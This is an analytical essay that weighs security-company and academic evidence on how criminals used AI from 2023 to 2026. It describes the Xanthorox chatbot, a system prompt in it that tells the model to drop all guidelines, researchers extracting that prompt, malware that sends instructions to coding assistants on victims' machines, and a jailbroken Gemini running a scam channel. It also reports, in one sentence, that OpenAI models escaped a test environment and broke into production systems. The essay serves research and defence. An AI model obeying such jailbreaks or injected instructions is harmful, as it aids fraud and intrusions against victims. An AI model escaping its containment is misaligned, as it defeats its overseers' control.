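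Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had received three cases, including the Arup theft. They had also found 21 deepfake clips of officials and celebrities online, but nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of these clips. In the first five months of 2026 they recorded 11,565 technology crimes and no deepfake scams, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). Police can count a deepfake only if someone recognises it, so the figures may miss convincing ones. Still, they fit badly with the researchers' remark that deepfake scams were "quickly becoming very fashionable".

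### Testing Xanthorox

With Xanthorox, the researchers could study a product instead of its advertising. Its developer announced the chatbot on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. Anyone could find it, because the developer had a website, a GitHub page and a YouTube channel with tutorials. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, the marketing presented Xanthorox as a tool for cybercrime. The developer still insisted that it was for security research and threatened to ban customers who used it for phishing.

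The developer's main claim was that Xanthorox ran its own models on its own servers, with no connection to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so customers could expect privacy. Earlier products such as Evil-GPT had relied on other companies' models. Access cost $300 a month, well over twice the original price of WormGPT, and the developer accepted only cryptocurrency. An advanced package at $2,500 a year added fine-tuning to the customer's needs. A separate product, Agentex, would supposedly turn a plain description of ransomware into a finished program.

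*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* (November 2025), by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, describes their hands-on test of Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot. It doesn't explain how they got access, though Trend Micro says it never pays criminals.

Xanthorox was good at writing malicious code. The researchers asked it for one program to run a hidden payload while avoiding common signs of malware, and another to disguise the code on a malicious website. Both results were effective, easy to read and came with clear instructions. The researchers judged the first good enough to use as it was or to build on. They did not report testing either program against antivirus software or giving an ordinary chatbot the same tasks.

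Xanthorox was much worse as a source of information. The interface had a switch for internet access, but turning it on produced an error message. The chatbot could not look up companies or people, or read criminal forums. It had no information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities, which are among the most useful things an attacker could ask about. It had no stolen passwords or card numbers, although it would write code to sort through stolen data. The researchers did not test phishing because of the developer's threat, and they knew Agentex only from a demonstration video.

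The researchers called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming" and advised readers to watch such tools without fearing them. That is a fair reading of the tests, and a restrained one for a company with products to sell. They had used Trend Micro's forthcoming AI Scanner in the tests and recommended another of its products for filtering malicious requests.

### Finding Gemini behind it

The researchers first asked Xanthorox for its system prompt, which it readily provided. The prompt contained a jailbreak that told the model to ignore all guidelines and moral limits, and to play a flirtatious woman with a dark sense of humour. This was odd, because a developer who trains a model doesn't need a prompt to stop it refusing, and free models without refusals are easy to find. A jailbreak makes sense if another company has trained the model to refuse.

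That clue does not rule out a jailbroken free model on a private server, since many free models also refuse malicious requests. In that case, the developer's claim to have built the model would be false, but the claims about servers and privacy could still be true.

The researchers therefore asked Xanthorox what its underlying model was. On several occasions the answer was Google's Gemini Pro. If that was true, Xanthorox was relying on Google's servers, because Google runs Gemini only on its own machines and releases models for private use under the name Gemma. The researchers also asked about the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The answer was 72,000 tokens, from which they inferred that Xanthorox was using Gemini Pro 1.0.

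A language model's description of itself is weak evidence, because the model can't inspect the computer it runs on. It produces a likely answer from its training and the text it has been given. If its training data include conversations with another chatbot, it may give that chatbot's name. The operator can also supply a name in the system prompt or through fine-tuning. Asking again doesn't help much, because the same cause tends to produce the same wrong answer.

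The evidence for the system prompt is stronger, because the prompt is part of the text the model receives and the model can copy it out. The researchers got the same prompt on repeated attempts, sometimes without asking, and an invented one would probably have varied. Their account of the fine-tuning is less reliable. They asked the chatbot to summarise its training examples and concluded that most served to remove its inhibitions, but those examples aren't part of the text a model receives when it answers.

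The Gemini answer is more credible because the developer was telling customers that Xanthorox had nothing to do with Google, and so had no reason to plant that name. The exact version is much more doubtful, because the 72,000 figure came only from the chatbot and the researchers cited no specification linking it to Gemini Pro 1.0. They were more cautious about the system as a whole, and allowed that it might be using several companies' models as the opportunity arose.

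The researchers sent their findings to Google, which replied that Xanthorox "was accessing our models" in violation of its rules. This is far stronger evidence than anything the chatbot could have said, because Google could check its own records and had little to gain from admitting that a criminal service was using its product. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox was not a custom AI but a combination of open-source software and several commercial AI products, including Gemini. The researchers had therefore been right about Gemini and about their suspicion that Xanthorox also used other models, though Google did not confirm the version of Gemini.

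The worst consequence for customers was the loss of privacy. They paid $300 a month for a chatbot that supposedly kept their requests private, but at least some of those requests went to Google. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, automated systems scan use of the Gemini API, which other programs use to send requests to the model, and staff may investigate suspicious projects.

Sancho and colleagues suggested that this monitoring also explained the missing internet access, since visits to criminal websites might have exposed the service. That is possible, but the developer was already risking exposure by sending requests for malware to Google, so the switch may instead have been broken.

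The researchers expected criminals to keep accepting such risks because models run on their own computers still could not match those of the large companies. They speculated that criminals might eventually use small models for specialised tasks, or spread many of them across hijacked devices. For now, a service like Xanthorox depends on companies that can cut it off. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had connected with Xanthorox, but the developer could still use the other commercial products behind the service.

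## The 2026 reports and how outside evidence compares with them

In December 2025, a month after the Xanthorox test, Trend Micro published a much bolder forecast. In *VibeCrime*, Hilt and McArdle predicted that criminals would hand whole operations over to agentic AI, meaning systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. At present a criminal buys malware from one seller and stolen data from another, then combines them. Hilt and McArdle expected specialised agents to do this work, with another program planning the attack and directing them. They called this a move from "Cybercrime-as-a-Service" to "Cybercrime-as-a-Sidekick". It could also make schemes profitable that now cost too much in labour, such as frauds that need long conversations with thousands of people, because an AI system can hold all the conversations at once.

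They built two prototypes. One sorted the data from a ransomware attack, picked out the most valuable victims and wrote extortion emails to their executives. The other read licence plates from exposed security cameras, matched them with leaked records and sent the owners messages about parking violations. The prototypes show that skilled researchers can build such systems from easily available parts, but not that a criminal would earn more by using them. Hughes and colleagues make a similar objection to laboratory demonstrations in general, because older and simpler methods may cost criminals less.

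Hilt and McArdle based the timing on three rules that the team had used in 2024 to explain why criminals were slow to adopt AI. They now used the same rules to predict a sudden surge in adoption, a "nexus event", once AI met all three conditions and existing criminal business models began to fail. They thought this was close because ransomware was becoming less successful.

Hilt and McArdle were right about ransomware. In its report on a study of the first half of 2026 by the security company Flashpoint, SiliconANGLE put total ransom payments at $820 million, down about 8 per cent, and the share of victims who paid at 28 per cent. But Flashpoint also found that cybercriminals still worked as specialists selling services to one another, the arrangement that AI agents were supposed to replace. Hilt and McArdle had conceded that most criminals were still experimenting with rudimentary AI.

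### "Industrialization" without an explosion

The fourth survey of the criminal underground followed on 28 January 2026, according to Trend Micro's *Security News*. In it, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that criminal AI had moved "decisively from experimentation to industrialization" and was increasingly doing harm "at an industrial scale". They also forecast that it "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better". The two claims are compatible, because a well-organised industry can grow slowly, but one has better evidence than the other.

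The researchers reported that the weekly stream of new chatbot brands had stopped and that a handful of established sellers now dominated. Their examples don't illustrate this very well. Several Telegram channels were using the WormGPT name, and the researchers doubted one website's claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. DevilGPT mostly collected other AI tools, KawaiiGPT was a free wrapper around commercial models, and Xanthorox relied on Gemini. As in 2024, the researchers found no criminals running a model they had built themselves. These findings support a more modest conclusion, that jailbreak-as-a-service had become the normal way to sell a criminal chatbot.

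The survey has no figures for victims, losses or attacks, which a claim about industrial-scale harm needs. One of its main examples of corporate fraud is a state operation in which North Korean workers get remote jobs under false identities. Elsewhere the researchers were careful to distinguish state groups from ordinary criminals. After Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group with suspected ties to China had used its model, Claude, for espionage, they warned that this did not mean ordinary criminals had the same needs or skills.

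The forecast of steady improvement is therefore better supported than the announcement of industrialization, because the researchers had seen the same business model run more reliably.

### Malware that asks a model for code

The survey's most careful argument is about malware that requests code from a language model during an attack and then runs it. The researchers listed five such programs. Ukraine's computer emergency team had found one in attacks on state agencies and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. Google thought another was still in development. A third, which the security company ESET had reported as ransomware, turned out to be an experiment at New York University.

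Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted that many criminals would adopt the technique. Malware that uses a commercial model has to carry an access key, and the AI company can revoke the key as soon as it notices the abuse, which disables the feature in every copy. The malware could download a whole model instead, but a download of 10 GB or more is likely to attract attention. Models also give different answers to the same request, which makes this kind of malware less predictable than conventional malware. If a criminal tells 100 infected computers to obtain code for an attack, some will get code that behaves differently and some will get code that doesn't run.

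Unpredictability matters most when many machines have to act together, and less in a small, targeted attack, where the researchers accepted that the technique might work. In March 2026, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, revealed a gap in the points about keys and downloads. It described an attack from August 2025 in which malware gave instructions to AI coding assistants already on the victims' computers, so the attackers needed neither their own key nor a download.

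Criminals can also avoid most of these problems by using the model themselves instead of having the malware call it. Any analyst who examines the malware then won't find the criminals' keys in it, and the criminals can test the code before using it. So Ciancaglini and Sancho could be right about malware that calls a model even if criminals' use of AI grew quickly.

### Patriot Bait

A man whom Trend Micro calls "bandcampro" used AI in this way. According to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, he is a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on a Telegram channel for Trump supporters and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The company found his server with its contents exposed, so it could read his files and his conversations with Gemini. This is much better evidence of use than a sales thread. (The company dates the discovery to May 2026 but also writes that it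 first told paying subscribers in February.)

From September 2025 he used AI to automate the operation. A jailbroken Gemini, which he accessed through 73 probably stolen keys, wrote posts, managed servers, fixed code and guessed passwords. After one session of about 16 hours, his new program posted every 20 minutes through the night while he slept, and by mistake it included Russian slang in the English text.

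Trend Micro confirmed that he had:

- cracked 29 WordPress administrator accounts, including some at legal offices and medical practices
- broken into at least one company
- emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet

His main plan was to drive up the price of his cryptocurrency token and sell it to his followers, but it produced no meaningful returns. The chatbot that was supposed to recruit followers was not working when the researchers examined it.

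Trend Micro attributed the channel's audience of about 17,000 to his use of AI, but gave no subscriber count from before he automated the channel. He had started it in February 2021, more than four years earlier. The company also didn't compare Gemini's password guesses with an ordinary word list. He also gave subscribers a legitimate remote-access program disguised as a cryptocurrency wallet, an old trick that doesn't require AI.

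The case shows that one person with limited skills could use a commercial model to do several people's jobs at almost no cost. It doesn't show how many others are doing the same, and this man may be more careless than most of them, since he left his server open. Trend Micro reasonably concluded that AI had scaled up the operation without guaranteeing its success.

### Later reports in 2026

By March, Girnus and colleagues were calling criminal use of autonomous AI "inevitable". On 29 July, Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Reports Nation-State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) announced that state-backed attackers had used AI in more stages of their intrusions than in any earlier half-year the company had tracked. A month later, the company's Japanese site used similar language about crime.

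In Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), a review of the first half of the year, Katsuyuki Okamoto wrote that AI had developed from an aid into an autonomous attacker. His main example was JADEPUFFER, ransomware reported in July 2026. An AI agent had reportedly carried out the whole attack, from the break-in to the ransom note, and corrected its own errors within tens of seconds. The attack was reported shortly after the end of the 12-to-24-month period in which the team had expected disruptive attacks to remain uncommon, but a single case doesn't establish that such attacks had become widespread.

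The State of AI Security report for the first half of 2026 was less alarming. According to Moneycab's *KI-Angriffe treffen im ersten Halbjahr 2026 nicht das Modell, sondern sein Umfeld* (2026), TrendAI rejected the idea that AI was creating fundamentally new kinds of attack and argued that it was speeding up existing ones. TrendAI estimated that AI could cut the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and a working attack from weeks to hours. That estimate came from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest for security researchers, so it describes what experts can do. Criminals seemed less focused on new flaws, since over 70 per cent of the attack code they sought underground targeted flaws more than two years old.

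In the most informative of these later reports, Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (23 October 2026), Joseph Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa analysed three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. The servers held tools, target lists and command histories. In one case, an AI agent platform handled the whole process. In another, people planned the attack and used AI for help. In the third, there were only traces of AI in the tools. The attackers got in through the usual weaknesses, outdated systems and configuration mistakes.

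Trend Micro had therefore changed its view of AI autonomy, though it still held that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. In January, Ciancaglini and Sancho had associated agents mainly with state-backed groups. By October, their colleagues had direct evidence of an agent platform built to run every stage of an attack, although the introduction to their findings does not identify its operators as ordinary criminals.

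### Evidence from forums

The main academic study of criminal forums is by Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The University of Edinburgh summed it up with the advice "don't panic yet". The researchers searched their collection for AI terms and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic, closely analysed 3,203 of them, and read more than 20,000 further discussions.

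They agreed with Trend Micro that criminals mostly use mainstream models and that chatbots built for crime are disappointing. Interest in those chatbots had been falling since early 2024. The developers of one told forum users that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

But they found no sign of the "collapsed" barrier to entry that Ciancaglini and Sancho had described. Coding assistants mainly saved time for people who could already program. AI was most useful in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Forum users said almost nothing about using agents to run criminal services. Most discussion of deepfakes in corporate fraud was about news reports, although one seller of sexual content described using a cloned voice and, occasionally, live deepfake video.

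Hughes and colleagues also found that the safety limits on commercial models worked better than they had expected. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. The researchers are openly critical of the AI industry, which makes this finding more credible.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Skilled criminals may keep useful methods to themselves or discuss them in private. Hughes and colleagues replied that a major change would still have produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier changes had. This is a good argument about ordinary cybercriminals but a weaker one about small groups that do everything themselves.

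Flashpoint's count gives a very different impression, with more than 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026. The company's collection includes closed chat channels, and it counted posts that merely discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. A seller who posts one advertisement in 500 channels could add 500 to the total. The figure is evidence of a great deal of talk, but it is little help in judging how well the tools work.

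### Evidence from attackers' machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave records of users' requests on the users' computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) and five colleagues at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed a collection of these logs from attackers' machines. Some users were writing malware and others were scaling up criminal campaigns. Many were looking for software flaws, but not all of this activity was necessarily criminal, because it included work for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reporting flaws).

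The Talos researchers agreed with the forum study about skill. Beginners could produce malicious programs that worked but had trouble improving them, while experts built sophisticated ones. The two studies disagree about safety limits. Most people in the logs got what they wanted without any sophisticated technique, and one person who met resistance switched to an uncensored model.

Part of the explanation may be that the collections capture different people. Someone who gives up after a few refusals may complain on a forum but leave few interesting logs, while someone who succeeds has little reason to post and may leave months of logs. The tasks differ too. A request to test a website for weaknesses can come from a criminal or a security professional, so it is harder for a model to judge than an explicit request for ransomware.

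Check Point Research, part of another security company, examined attacks themselves in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). The report describes AI doing hands-on work inside live intrusions, both in Chinese-linked espionage and in a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. It also describes one developer who used AI to produce an 88,000-line attack framework in under a week. Like Trend Micro, Check Point found that most attackers preferred jailbroken mainstream models to running their own.

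These incidents are strong evidence that criminals can use AI in this way, but they don't show how often it happens. In most of the cases in Check Point's *AI Security, 2026* (2026), the AI's role came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not through anything the victim detected. Careful attackers who run models on their own computers could escape notice entirely, which makes AI attacks look rarer than they are. Investigators also have more reason to write up a spectacular AI attack than a routine one without AI, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

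Forum posts and incident records can therefore both be accurate, since thousands of forum users may get little from AI while a few capable groups do serious damage with it. The dates also matter, because the forum data end in December 2025 and much of the evidence for autonomous attacks is from 2026. Hughes and colleagues dismissed scenarios in which AI breaks out of containment as "effectively science fiction". Biasini and colleagues recount that by July 2026 OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into production systems. No criminal was involved, but the incident showed that AI models were capable of this.

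Trend Micro, Cisco, Check Point and Flashpoint all sell security products or services, while the university researchers declared no competing interests. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to be wary of their general claims about scale, but less of a reason to doubt specific findings from logs and servers, especially where the companies also report failures.

### Citations of the series

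None of the 94 references in Hughes and colleagues' paper is a Trend Micro report, even though their findings on criminal chatbots are similar to Trend Micro's. They consider security companies' case studies useful illustrations but not objective data, because the companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

Sophos repeated the first survey's cautious conclusion when citing it in 2023, but the OECD's incident database, which drew on coverage of Trend Micro's publicity, omitted the researchers' caveats.
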